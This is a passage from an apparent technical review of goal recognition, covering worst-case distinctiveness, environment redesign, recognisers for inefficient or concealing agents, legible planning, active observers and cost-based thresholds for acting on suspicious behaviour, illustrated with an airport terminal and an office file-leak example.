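WCD = max { cost(p) : p is an ambiguous prefix }

Before the agent has done anything, its prefix is empty. Every plan begins with the empty prefix, so that prefix is ambiguous and the WCD can't be lower than 0. A WCD of 0 means that the agent's first action reveals its goal.

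In the terminal, a passenger who walks straight up can take four steps, to C5, without revealing which corner is the goal. The next step must be left or right, which reveals the goal because no shortest route to A5 goes right and none to E5 goes left. Passengers who turn earlier reveal their goal earlier, so the WCD is 4.

The office account also has a WCD of 4, the number of steps its two plans share. These steps have only one possible order, so every account stays ambiguous for all four, whereas in the terminal only the passengers who walk straight up stay ambiguous that long.

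### When the goal is certain

Every prefix of an ambiguous prefix is also ambiguous. Suppose p is ambiguous and q consists of the first few actions of p. Then two different goals each have a permitted plan that begins with p. Those plans also begin with q, so q fits both goals too.

A goal therefore cannot become ambiguous again once it is clear, because any shorter prefix of an ambiguous prefix is also ambiguous. Every permitted plan has an ambiguous opening, which may be empty, followed by a stretch that fits only one goal.

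Once the observed actions cost more than the WCD, the observer knows that at most one candidate goal fits them. In the terminal, this happens by the fifth step. A passenger who wanders may fit no goal, because they are not on a shortest route to anywhere. The observer can be sure of the true goal only if it is on the list and the agent keeps to the permitted plans.

When sensors are missing, the observer can only count the actions that the remaining sensors report. For each report, Keren and colleagues take the lowest cost of any action that could have produced it. They prove that only one goal fits the reports once the sum of these costs exceeds the worst-case distinctiveness (WCD).

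They also point out that the guarantee does not cover Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 recogniser, which ranks goals by cost difference. Suppose the terminal has a third candidate goal, a coffee counter at C3, and a passenger takes one step up. Reaching the counter costs 2 with that step and 4 without it, so the cost difference is −2. Reaching either corner costs 6 with or without the step, so the difference is 0. The recogniser therefore ranks the counter first, although the step lies on a shortest route to each of the three goals.

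If the passenger continues up to C4, a plan for the counter that includes all three steps has to turn back. Its cost is 4, and the cost of going straight there is 2, so the cost difference is now 2. The two corners still have a difference of 0, so they tie for first. Extending the prefix has increased the number of goals it indicates from one to two, which the theorem rules out when the test is whether a permitted plan fits. An observer who uses the cost difference therefore can't assume that the first goal to lead alone will stay ahead.

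Until the guarantee applies, the observer may have to consider several goals. Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, argue that many recognisers of physical movement settle on one goal too soon, and that testing their final answers can't detect this because the early guess may turn out to be right. Their program learns from recorded journeys how agents move towards a given destination. For each candidate destination, it generates complete paths that match the movement so far, and it compares the candidates using Bayes' rule.

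They tested the program on simulated robots, pedestrians at intersections and vehicles at roundabouts. During ambiguous stretches, it kept realistic probabilities for several destinations, while the comparison methods settled on one destination or became overconfident. However, it has to learn from journeys in the place where the observer will use it.

### Two imaginary passengers

The most direct way to calculate the WCD is to build up prefixes one action at a time and check which goals each one fits. A prefix p begins an optimal plan for a goal G exactly when

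cost(p) + lowest cost from there to G = lowest cost from the start to G

The search drops a prefix as soon as it fits fewer than two goals, since no continuation of it can be ambiguous. The terminal has 30 shortest routes, 15 to each corner, but the search extends only five prefixes: the empty one and the straight walks of one to four steps. Each check still requires new planner runs, which take too long in large problems.

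In 2014, Keren and colleagues found a way to do the calculation with one planning problem for each pair of goals. The problem has two imaginary passengers, one heading to each corner. They start together and move as a pair until they separate, which they can do at any point. Each joint step counts as 2 − ε steps instead of 2, where ε is a small number. Separating adds nothing to the count, and each step a passenger then takes alone counts as 1.

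A planner that minimises the total cost finds two shortest routes that share as many opening steps as possible. In the terminal, the best solution has four joint steps followed by two single steps for each passenger, at a total cost of 12 − 4ε. If the passengers separated after two steps, the total would be 12 − 2ε. The WCD is the cost of the shared steps for one passenger, here 4.

The discount has to be small enough that it never makes up for the added cost of a detour. When every action has a cost of 1, a detour adds at least 1, so the discounts have to add up to less than 1. The WCD is not known in advance, but a shared opening cannot cost more than an optimal plan for the nearer goal. That plan has a cost of 6 here, so any ε below 1/6 is safe.

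With more than two goals, the planner solves the problem for every pair of goals, and the WCD is the largest result. Twenty candidate words would make 190 pairs. The method was still much faster than the search in most domains. The average time fell from 46 seconds to 2 in the word-building domain and from 20 seconds to 0.4 in grid navigation.

The 2019 version extends the same idea. When agents may waste steps, each imaginary passenger gets a limit on the total cost of the route. When some sensors are missing, the discount applies whenever the two passengers produce the same observations, so it also applies to unseen steps.

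### Barriers, sensors and slack

Airport staff can lower the WCD with a single barrier between C1 and C2. Every passenger must then first step left or right, which reveals the goal at once, so the WCD falls from 4 to 0. The shortest routes still have six steps. Keren and colleagues require any redesign to keep the shortest route to each goal the same length. Among the redesigns that lower the WCD the most, they choose the one that removes the fewest actions.

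To find that redesign, a program tries removing single actions first, then pairs, and so on. The WCD calculation has already produced two plans that share the longest ambiguous prefix, and the WCD can't fall while both remain available, so the program only tries removing actions that occur in at least one of them. In the terminal, the two plans contain 8 of the 80 moves on the grid.

Missing sensors raise the WCD because they can hide a step that would reveal the goal. Suppose no sensor covers D1 or D5. A passenger heading for E5 can walk up to C5 and then step right unseen, which makes the WCD 5. The barrier lowers the WCD here too, but only to 1, because a passenger can still take the first step to D1 unseen. Adding a sensor at D1 lowers it to 0.

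The WCD also rises if agents don't always take the shortest route. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2015) extended the measure to agents that waste steps, by accident or on purpose. The 2019 version permits any plan for a goal that stays within a fixed slack of the optimal plan's length. The slack that raises the terminal's WCD to 6 is two steps in that article's introduction but at least four in a later passage.

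With a slack of 2, a route can have up to eight steps. A passenger can go left, up three times, right and up again, which takes six steps and ends at C5, two steps from either corner. No ambiguous prefix can be longer, because every cell is at least two steps from one of the corners, so the WCD is 6. By the same reasoning, a slack of 4 gives a WCD of 8. The article's higher figure seems to come from a walk in which a passenger bound for A5 first goes all the way to E5.

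| Terminal | WCD |
|---|---|
| Shortest routes, all cells covered by sensors | 4 |
| The same with one barrier | 0 |
| No sensors at D1 and D5 | 5 |
| No sensors at D1 and D5, one barrier | 1 |
| Slack of 2 | 6 |
| Slack of 2, one barrier | 6 |
| Slack of 4 | 8 |

The single barrier doesn't help against a passenger with a slack of 2, since the six-step walk to C5 goes around it. Keren and colleagues report that three barriers reduce the WCD to 0 in this case. Barriers above B1, C1 and D1 would achieve this, because a passenger who starts to the left then has to go as far as A1 before turning up, and E5 is too far from there. But this only works if passengers never return to a cell they have left. Otherwise, a passenger can step left and back, which leaves both corners within reach and makes the WCD 2. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Fraga Pereira and Borrajo, 2024)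 explicitly excludes plans that visit the same state twice.

Slack has a more serious effect in the office. If a backup may take one extra step, it can include sending the file to the outside address before sending it to the backup server. Even a completed theft is then an ambiguous prefix, because the account could still be making a backup. The WCD is 6, the length of the plan that sends the file to both places.

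The company also can't lower the office's WCD by removing actions, because both goals need all four shared steps. In some settings like this, restricting the order of the steps helps. Keren and colleagues describe a robot that stacks blocks out of sight while the observer hears each movement but can't tell which movement it is. The WCD is 3. A sensor on one of the blocks reduces it to 1. A gripper that can only open wider reduces it to 0, because the robot must then lift the block with the sensor first if it has one of the two goals. The steps in the office already have a fixed order, so the company would have to change the actions themselves. It could, for example, give backups their own login and allow only that login to reach the backup server. If that login could not send files anywhere else, the first step would reveal which of the two goals the account had.

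### How much redesign achieves

In 2019, Keren and colleagues measured the WCD for pairs of goals in eight planning domains. They also tried up to four changes per problem, without letting the lowest cost of any goal rise. These are averages for five of the domains:

| Domain | WCD, optimal plans | WCD, slack of 3 | WCD, optimal plans, some actions unseen | Reduction by removing or ordering actions, all actions seen |
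|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 10.1 | 12.1 | 13.9 | 1.3 |
| Grid with keys | 9.5 | 12.1 | 9.6 | 0.6 |
| Word building | 7.0 | 10.1 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Campus | 1.2 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Computer intrusion | 1.1 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 0 |

Redesign usually helps less than it does in the terminal example. In grid navigation, the changes lowered the WCD in 82% of the problems, but by only about an eighth on average. In the intrusion problems, removing or ordering actions never helped. Where some actions had been unseen, adding sensors lowered the WCD in 71% of those problems, by 1.7 on average.

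The results on the intrusion problems also depend heavily on the assumption that agents are optimal. An intruder who wastes no steps reveals which of two targets is real after a step or two, but allowing three spare steps raises the average WCD to almost five. Vered and colleagues' landmark recogniser, tested on suboptimal plans, needed about six actions to settle on an intruder's goal. The comparison is rough, because Keren and colleagues used smaller problems and only two goals at a time.

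Computing time also limits what redesign can achieve. Pozanco and colleagues sped up redesign by generating the optimal plans first and then comparing their openings. On the grid problems that both methods could improve, their program took an average of 8 seconds and lowered the WCD from 4.2 to 1.8, while the 2014 method took 345 seconds and lowered it to 2.2. But their program generated at most 1,000 plans, so it could miss a shared opening when there were more optimal plans than that. It lowered the WCD within 15 minutes in only about 16% of their 300 test problems.

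### The typical case

The WCD may not reflect what most agents do. Of the 15 shortest routes to A5, five start with a step to the left and only one goes straight up to C5. If passengers bound for A5 choose among these routes at random, the average ambiguous prefix has 1.3 steps. In the office, the average is 4. Both settings have a WCD of 4, so an observer who knew only the WCD would expect them to be equally difficult.

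The worst case is still the right one to plan for if the agent might choose its route to stay hidden. Pozanco and colleagues also measure the opposite extreme, how long every agent stays ambiguous whichever permitted plan it follows. In the terminal this is 0, because a passenger may turn at once. Someone who wanted to protect passengers' privacy could raise it to 4 by blocking the upward moves into A5, B5, D5 and E5, since every shortest route would then go through C5.

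*New metrics and algorithms for stochastic goal recognition design problems* (Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh, 2017) introduced *expected-case distinctiveness*, an average measure that weights each goal by how likely it is to be the true one. The paper covers stochastic settings, in which an action can have more than one outcome, as when a robot's wheels sometimes slip. It also corrected an earlier version of the WCD for such settings, which was meant to be the largest expected number of actions before the goal is clear but was not formally defined that way.

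An average weighted by the likelihood of each goal suits an airport that wants to direct most passengers efficiently. It suits security less well, because harmful goals are so rare that the average will hardly change when thieves find a way to stay hidden for longer.

Human behaviour complicates this further because people do not simply follow optimal plans with a fixed amount of slack. Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, recruited 200 people online to play navigation games on a 6 by 6 grid. A model that assumed they would take a shortest path predicted 71% of their moves in the test data, while a neural network trained on other players' moves predicted 84%. Part of this difference may be due to ties, since a model that expects one of several equally short routes can be wrong about a player who takes another.

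Kasumba and colleagues trained a second network to predict the WCD from a grid's layout, and used it to decide which cells to block or unblock when redesigning the grid. On a 13 by 13 grid, the exact methods could not finish a single problem in an hour. The researchers then had another 200 people walk through 30 layouts, some of them redesigned. A Bayesian recogniser identified people's goals from partial routes more accurately in the layouts redesigned with the model of human behaviour than in the originals.

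With this faster, more realistic method, the observer no longer has a guarantee. The second network estimates the WCD, with a typical error of about 0.4 steps on the larger grid when agents are optimal. Kasumba and colleagues also define the measure differently. They take the one path that their model of the agent predicts for each goal and count how many opening steps the paths share. This measures the agent's expected behaviour, so a real person's goal could stay ambiguous for longer.

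### Agents that choose revealing plans

A cooperative agent can reveal its goal earlier without any change to the setting. A passenger, for example, can turn towards the right corner on the first step without lengthening the route. Researchers call a plan *legible* if it makes its goal easy to distinguish from the other candidates.

Persiani and Hellström measure legibility by running a goal recogniser on every prefix of a plan. The more probability the recogniser gives the true goal, the higher the prefix scores, and the plan's legibility is the average over all its prefixes. To find a legible plan, their program has a planner generate up to 200 varied plans for the true goal. It then chooses the one with the highest value of

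legibility − γ × cost

where γ sets how much the agent cares about keeping the plan cheap.

The program has to calculate legibility from the observer's point of view. In one example, a robot searches a building while a commander follows its position on a map that doesn't show the obstacles. The robot takes a less efficient route over some of the obstacles, because the most efficient route would seem to the commander to lead towards other rooms.

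They tested the method on nine domains with four candidate goals per problem. The table shows the averages for six of those domains when the observer sees every action. A value of 1 means no change from the optimal plan.

| Domain | Legibility, γ = 0 | Cost, γ = 0 | Legibility, γ = 0.01 | Cost, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivery | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Word building | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
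| Kitchen | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Grid with keys | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Computer intrusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the campus domain, an agent could become clearly more legible for about 10% more effort. The high scores for parcel delivery and word building are less impressive, because some of those plans repeat a loop of actions that raises the score without making progress. The scores come from a recogniser, and Persiani and Hellström leave to future work whether human observers would find the plans clearer.

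In the intrusion domain, the program found no plan more legible than the optimal one. The office account has the same problem, so a clerk who wants to reveal the goal before the fifth step needs another signal, such as a file name.

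## Routes on maps: agents that err, wander or hide their goal

A passenger on the way to a gate may double back for coffee, take a wrong turn or try to hide where they are going. Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, proved that an observer with a map can rank an agent's possible destinations using only its starting point and current position. This avoids most of the work of planner-based recognition, in which the observer has to track the whole walk and recalculate the costs after every move.

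### Ranking goals without the path

Masters and Sardina use the simpler form of the cost difference, which subtracts the lowest cost of any route to the goal. They prove that it equals Ramírez and Geffner's version unless every lowest-cost route to the goal passes through all the observed places.

Let s be the start, n the agent's current position, and K the lowest cost of getting from s to n by way of the places where the observer saw the agent. If c(n, G) is the lowest cost of getting from n to goal G, then

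Δ(G, O) = K + c(n, G) − c(s, G)

K is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the observer compares two of them:

Δ(G₁, O) − Δ(G₂, O) = [c(n, G₁) − c(s, G₁)] − [c(n, G₂) − c(s, G₂)]

The ranking therefore depends only on how much closer the agent has come to each goal since it set out.

The airport terminal from the last section has two gates and a coffee counter. A passenger who is now at B3 could have walked there directly from the entrance at C1 in three steps. Another passenger might have wandered towards the right-hand wall first and arrived after seven steps.

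| Goal | Steps from C1 | Steps from B3 | Change | Cost difference, direct walk | Cost difference, wandering walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate A5 | 6 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 4 |
| Gate E5 | 6 | 5 | −1 | 2 | 6 |
| Counter C3 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 6 |

A5 leads by two after either walk. The counter is one step away, but the passenger has come only one step closer to it since entering.

Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, tested the idea on 774 problems from maps of the computer game StarCraft and layouts of connected rooms. These are the average times in seconds when the agent took a somewhat inefficient route and the observer saw a true prefix of it:

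| Map and share of route seen | Ramírez and Geffner | Simpler cost difference | Current position only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms, 20% | 94.6 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| Rooms, 80% | over 180 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Landscapes, 20% | 35.2 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Landscapes, 80% | 55.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

All three methods always ranked the same goal first or tied for first, but the position-only method often gave different probabilities from the other two. An observer who knows the entrances and destinations can calculate the rankings for every cell in advance and start tracking people only when they enter a cell where a sensitive destination ranks first.

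The proof assumes that an agent's position describes its whole situation, that the agent visited the observed places in the order seen, and that it was not doing another task at the same time. These conditions hold on maps but not in many other settings. For example, the latest action on an office account does not show which files were copied earlier.

### More wandering, more confidence

In the same example, Ramírez and Geffner's formula for turning costs into probabilities wrongly gives A5 a higher probability when the passenger behaves more erratically. With β = 1 and equal priors, the probability is 68% after the direct walk and 78% after the wandering one.

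This happens because the formula gives a goal a likelihood of only 0.5 when the cost difference is 0. After the direct walk, A5's likelihood is therefore about four times that of each rival. As the cost differences grow, the ratio approaches e², or about 7.4. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, prove that the leading goal always gains when an agent wastes the same amount of effort with respect to every goal. They also found that goal mirroring, which scores each goal by a ratio of costs instead of a difference, comes to favour whichever goal had the highest cost to reach from the start if the agent wanders enough.

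Their remedy begins with a plain exponential formula:

P(G | O) is proportional to e^(−βΔ(G, O))

K now cancels from both the probabilities and the ranking, so with a fixed β both walks give A5 79%. To make the recogniser less confident about the wanderer, Masters and Sardina let β depend on how efficient the walk has been. For each goal, they divide the lowest cost of reaching it from the start by the lowest cost of a route that includes the observations. The largest of these ratios, R, measures how rational the agent looks under the most favourable interpretation. They set β to R raised to a power that the observer chooses, 2 in their examples.

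The direct walk to B3 is on a shortest route to A5, so R is 1 and the probability of A5 stays at 79%. The wanderer will need at least ten steps to reach A5 instead of six, so R is 0.6, β is 0.36, and the probability of A5 falls to 51%.

Masters and Sardina also worked through a longer walk that zigzags between three goals. The table shows the leading goal at five points on the way:

| Point | Leading goal | Ramírez and Geffner, β = 1 | Masters and Sardina |
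|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 97% | 98% |
| 2 | third | 98% | 63% |
| 3 | second | 61% | 39% |
| 4 | first | over 99% | 60% |
| 5 | third | 61% | 36% |

An observer who acted whenever confidence in a goal passed 90% would have acted three times with the older formula, but only at the first point with the new one. Both formulas rank the goals in the same order, though, and differ only in the confidence they assign.

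The recogniser is also slow to regain confidence after an agent wanders. If the wandering passenger at B3 now walks straight to gate A5, R stays at 0.6, and the recogniser gives A5 a probability of only 77% when the passenger reaches it. Masters and Sardina leave to future work how the recogniser should regain confidence in an agent that is "back on track". A low R also does not explain the agent's behaviour, for which they list deception, drunkenness and costs that the observer did not anticipate as possible reasons.

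### People and programs that plan badly

Another way to deal with inefficient agents is to model how they come to choose poor routes. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that people recognise goals by working backwards from actions, using a rough model of how agents plan. In this model, an agent usually takes the step that leaves the shortest remaining route to its goal, but sometimes takes a worse one. The method, called *Bayesian inverse planning*, uses Bayes' rule to turn the probability of the observed steps under each possible goal into a probability for that goal.

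Baker and colleagues compared several versions of the model with human judgements. They showed 16 people animations of an "alien" moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, and paused each one for a judgement. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had had in mind at an earlier point. The table shows the correlation between each model's answers and the average human answers:

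| Model of the agent | Judging as the path unfolds | Judging an earlier point |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| One final goal, perhaps with a subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| The goal may change after any step | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Only the latest move counts | 0.96 | 0.91 |

In some mazes, a wall had a gap that offered a short cut to goal B. When the alien went around the wall instead, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even while the latest moves fitted both. If the alien then turned towards B, people switched to B at once. The model with changing goals reproduced both judgements. The fixed-goal model still favoured A after the turn, and the model that used only the latest move could not use the evidence from the detour. Such cases were a small part of the experiment, so the latest-move model scored almost as well overall.

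These correlations measure how closely a model's judgments match those of human observers, not whether they are right. Allowing for changes of goal also makes earlier evidence count for less. The best fit to the first experiment had a 25% chance of a change after each step, which gives an agent a 6% chance of keeping one goal through ten steps. That rate might suit the experiment's alien moving through a maze, but a security observer who assumed it would soon discount an early suspicious action.

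Inefficient movement does not always make a goal harder to recognise. *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* cites experiments by Berkovitz (2018) in which people often recognised the goal quickly when the motion was far from optimal and more slowly when it was optimal.

Baker and colleagues' agent knows the best route and occasionally departs from it, but real agents often make mistakes because they have not thought far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches for a plan until it uses up a randomly chosen search budget. The agent then follows a partial plan towards the most promising state it found, and plans again from there.

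Their recogniser keeps several hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan for it. When a new observation arrives, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted that observation. It extends a plan only when the agent has reached the plan's end or departed from it, so the recogniser never needs a complete plan for every goal.

This approach can recognise a goal that the agent has made impossible to reach. In one example, an agent in a maze wants a blue gem behind two locked doors. It uses its only key on the first door, without noticing that it should have collected two more keys. No plan that starts this way reaches the blue gem, so a recogniser that considers only successful plans would rule out the true goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' recogniser drops a red gem as a candidate when the agent walks past the door leading to it, and settles on the blue gem when the agent unlocks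 the first of the two doors.

In a pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal on ten routes, six of them inefficient or failed. The recogniser's answers correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a model that assumes the agent makes random errors in single steps. That older model treats undoing a step as a fairly likely slip, so when an agent turned back for a second key, it kept favouring the goal the agent had just abandoned.

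Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also measured how often each recogniser ranked the true goal first:

| Domain | Candidate goals | Limited planner, ¼ of route seen | Limited planner, ¾ seen | Random errors, ¼ seen | Random errors, ¾ seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 53% | 67% | 33% | 92% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 74% | 33% | 33% |
| Word building | 5 | 78% | 91% | 42% | 56% |
| Computer intrusion | 20 | 65% | 87% | 5% | 5% |

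The older model did no better than guessing in two domains because its calculations had not finished. When the researchers gave it the test routes in advance, so that it could focus its calculations on the relevant states, it identified 94% of intrusion goals after a quarter of the route. The new recogniser's advantage there was therefore mainly speed, averaging 28 seconds per step against almost 18 minutes for the older model.

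The non-optimal routes in this test were generated with the same agent model that the recogniser uses, which gives the recogniser an advantage. Given the first three quarters of routes by five human volunteers, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in word building. It did worst, at 43%, on word-building agents that estimated more crudely how close they were to finishing. The model also treats every detour as the result of limited planning, and cannot represent an agent that takes one deliberately.

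### What limits concealment

An agent that wants to hide its goal can keep it ambiguous for longer by taking a less efficient route. How long it can do so depends on how much inefficiency it can accept and on the steps it cannot avoid.

On a map, the unavoidable part is the approach to the goal. Suppose the agent is at a distance d from its goal G, where distance means the cost of the cheapest route. Let a be the distance from the start to G, b the distance from the start to another goal H, and c the distance between the two goals. If moves cost the same in both directions, H is at least c − d away from the agent, since otherwise there would be a shorter way between G and H. G therefore ranks ahead of H whenever d − a is less than (c − d) − b, which gives

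d < (c + a − b) / 2

Masters and Sardina take the smallest such value over all the other goals and call it the *radius of maximum probability*. In one of their examples, two goals are 8 and 11 from the start and 9 from each other, so their radii are 3 and 6. Because the ranking ignores the path, the agent's goal ranks first once the agent is inside that goal's radius, whatever the agent did earlier.

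For gate A5 in the terminal, the radius is (4 + 6 − 6) / 2, or 2. A passenger who can take at most B steps needs at least two of them for the approach, so A5 can fail to be the sole top-ranked goal for at most B − 2 steps. This limit is four steps for a passenger on a shortest route, six with two steps to spare and eight with four. These figures equal the terminal's worst-case distinctiveness under the measure that Keren and colleagues extended to agents that waste steps.

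The counter at C3 is on a shortest route to each gate, so its radius is (4 + 2 − 6) / 2 = 0. An observer therefore can't tell that a passenger is going there until the passenger stops. A harmful goal that lies on the way to an ordinary one is equally hard to recognise early.

The radius also assumes equal priors. If one passenger in a thousand goes to A5 and the rest go to E5, the exponential formula with β = 1 shrinks A5's radius by ln(999) / 2, or about 3.5. The radius was 2, so A5 is never the more probable goal. Even for a passenger standing at gate A5, the odds of A5 against E5 are 55 to 999.

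Taking a less efficient route to hide a goal lowers R, and Masters and Sardina suggest that a system could flag possible deception when its confidence drops below a set level. They cite a study by Jian and colleagues (2006) in which people who drew a path intending to deceive typically chose a very inefficient one. But lost travellers and shoppers also have a low R, so the flag can only justify a closer look. Without the flag, the adjustable formula would help an agent that hides its goal. For a passenger who reached A5 after the wandering walk, the evidence would multiply the odds by about 4 instead of 55.

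### An observer that moves

Unlike the observers described so far, the observer in *active goal recognition* also acts to gain evidence, for example by moving to a better viewpoint or choosing where to put a sensor. Two research groups formalised this approach around 2019 and 2020.

A sensor can often distinguish goals better in a place where it detects fewer people. Suppose passengers in the terminal choose at random among the shortest routes to A5 and E5, and the staff have one sensor. Two thirds of the routes to each gate go through C2, so a detection there has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds. E4 is on 10 of the 15 routes to E5 and none of the routes to A5, so a passenger detected there must be heading for E5. If a passenger has had time to pass E4 and a sensor there hasn't detected them, the odds of A5 triple, because only a third of the passengers heading for E5 avoid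 that cell.

Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, applied this reasoning to an observer that moves around a grid. The observer keeps a probability for every combination of the agent's position and goal. At each step, it predicts where the agent would go next under each goal, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities with what it sees. Seeing no agent is also evidence, because it rules out the positions in view.

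The observer chooses its own next move by simulating possible futures and preferring those in which the sum of the squared goal probabilities is high. With two goals, this sum is 0.5 when they are equally likely and 1 when one is certain, so the observer favors moves that should reduce its uncertainty.

In the tests, the agent had three possible goals and followed a cost map that the observer could not see, so its route often looked inefficient. The observer saw at most a 5 by 5 area in front of it. Zhang and colleagues compared their planning observer with a simpler one that always headed for the agent's most likely position. Two others used a passive recogniser adapted from Masters and Sardina's position-only method. One of these moved at random, and the other searched for the agent and then followed it. The table shows how often the observer gave the true goal a probability above 50% by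 the end of the journey:

| Grid and starting distance | Random moves, passive | Search and follow, passive | Head for likeliest position | Plan ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10, 3 cells | 24% | 66% | 82% | 82% |
| 10 by 10, 7 cells | 18% | 34% | 68% | 66% |
| 20 by 20, 3 cells | 28% | 54% | 80% | 86% |
| 20 by 20, 10 cells | 12% | 16% | 60% | 30% |

Planning ahead helped when the agent was close, but on the large grid it did much worse than the simple rule when the agent was far away. The planner searched only about four steps ahead on that grid, and probably few of its simulated futures included a sighting of the agent. The method of inference made a more consistent difference. When both recognisers received the same observations, the one that used empty views as evidence settled on the true goal earlier in every setting.

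An observer that identifies the goal by the end of a journey may still do so too late to intervene. On the large grid, the observer using the simple rule settled on the true goal with an average of 45% of the journey left when the agent started nearby, but only 22% when it started ten cells away, counting failures as 0%. The observer could also pass through obstacles that blocked the agent, which a guard in a real building could not do.

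Zhang and colleagues assume keyhole recognition, in which the agent ignores the observer. An agent that saw a guard approaching might change its route, and the observer's predictions would then be wrong unless the observer had also modelled that reaction.

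## Suspicious behaviour: when to act on an ambiguous prefix

An observer doesn't have to know an agent's goal before acting. If one of the possible goals is dangerous enough, even a small chance of it can justify a response. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka (2007), in *Incorporating Observer Biases in Keyhole Plan Recognition (Efficiently!)*, built this idea into the recogniser. Their method, *utility-based plan recognition*, ranks explanations by their expected cost to the observer:

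expected cost of an explanation = its probability × its cost to the observer if true

Ranking goals by expected cost can put an unlikely but dangerous goal first. *Efficient Hybrid Algorithms for Plan Recognition* (Avrahami-Zilberbrand, 2009) gives the example of Jack, who is in a liquor store with a gun in his pocket. The recogniser gives shopping a probability of 89% and robbery 2.2%. For the shop owner, shopping has a cost of 0 and robbery a cost of 100, so robbery ranks first with an expected cost of 2.2% × 100 = 2.2. This gives the owner a reason to watch Jack closely.

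In another example, an airport camera shows a passenger stop and bend down, but not whether the passenger has a bag. The passenger is either putting a bag down (40%) or picking one up (60%). Putting a bag down has a loss of 10, because the passenger may leave it there, and picking one up has a loss of 0. The expected losses are therefore 4 and 0, so putting a bag down ranks first even though it is less likely.

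Avrahami-Zilberbrand contrasts ranking by expected cost with an older recogniser for simulated air combat, which always assumed the worst explanation, however improbable. But ranking by expected cost does the same whenever the innocent explanations have a cost of 0. A robbery with a one-in-a-billion probability and a cost of 100 still ranks above shopping with a cost of 0. The observer therefore also needs a threshold of expected cost below which it does nothing.

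### A fast filter and a ranking

Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka's full system has two stages. The first compares the observations so far with a plan library of ordinary behaviour and keeps every explanation consistent with them. This stage is very fast because it calculates no probabilities. If no explanation is left, the system reports an anomaly. Otherwise, the second stage calculates the expected cost of each remaining explanation, and the system reports suspicious behaviour if the highest reaches the threshold.

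The first stage needs no examples of attacks, which is useful in places such as airports, where recorded attacks are very rare. But only the second stage can detect a thief whose steps all look like those of a backup, and only if the library's author has listed theft as a possible explanation and rated how harmful it would be.

The ranking takes time proportional to the size of the library, its depth and the number of observations. A more general version can make costs depend on context, such as whether Jack is in a liquor store or a jeweller's, but it is too slow for large problems. The fast version also can't follow an agent that interrupts one plan for another and later returns to the first, as an intruder does when mixing a harmful plan with ordinary work.

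### Tests on walkers and drivers

To test the first stage, Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka took three walking paths from video clips and made 100 noisy copies of each. They built the library from one path. Another curved away near the end, and the third included a U-turn. When the system let walkers stray 11 to 15 centimetres beyond the library's grid squares, it flagged all the walkers who curved away and none of the normal ones.

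These results don't account for when the alarm came. At the lower end of that range, the alarm came on average before the walker had left the normal path, so the system was right only by accident. Timing was best with a margin of 16 centimetres, when 1% of the alarms were too early and 1% too late. With a margin of 15 centimetres, the system detected every U-turn within 2.5 seconds.

They also used tracks from a commercial camera system. Of 164 normal tracks, the filter wrongly flagged four, or 2.4%. It correctly flagged one U-turn and one person who stood still for too long, but these were the only abnormal tracks in the tests.

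All tests of the second stage were simulations. In one, 100 drivers zigzagged between two lanes and 100 drove safely, and a tenth of the observations recorded the wrong lane. Each lane change carried a penalty of 10, and the system added up the highest expected penalty at each of 20 observations. With a threshold of 50, it caught all the dangerous drivers and cleared 99% of the safe ones.

### When a check is worth its cost

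The threshold of 50 suited that simulation, but an observer can also derive a threshold from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability of harm, h the harm that an intervention would prevent, and c the cost of a needless intervention. An observer who does nothing loses p × h on average. An observer who intervenes loses (1 − p) × c, assuming that the intervention always works and costs nothing when it is justified. Intervening is better when

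(1 − p) × c < p × h

which means that

p > c / (c + h)

*Detection of Suspicious Behavior from a Sparse Set of Multiagent Interactions* (Kaluža, Kaminka and Tambe, 2012) makes the same comparison between the expected cost of stopping a passenger and that of letting the passenger go.

In the office, suppose that one export in 10,000 is a leak. The four shared opening steps leave that probability unchanged. If a leak costs 20,000, the rule gives these thresholds for three possible responses:

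| Response | Cost if needless | Probability of a leak required | Worth it at 1 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check before the file leaves | 1 | 0.005% | yes |
| Telephone call to the account's owner | 20 | 0.1% | no |
| Suspension of the account | 1,000 | 4.8% | no |

Over 10,000 exports, the quick checks cost about 10,000 in total and prevent one leak that would have cost 20,000. They are worth making even though 9,999 of the exports are genuine backups. The observer can therefore act sensibly on an ambiguous prefix without learning anything from it.

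The answer depends heavily on figures the company can only estimate. If one export in 30,000 were a leak, or if each leak cost 5,000, the same checks would cost more than they saved.

### Why most alarms are false

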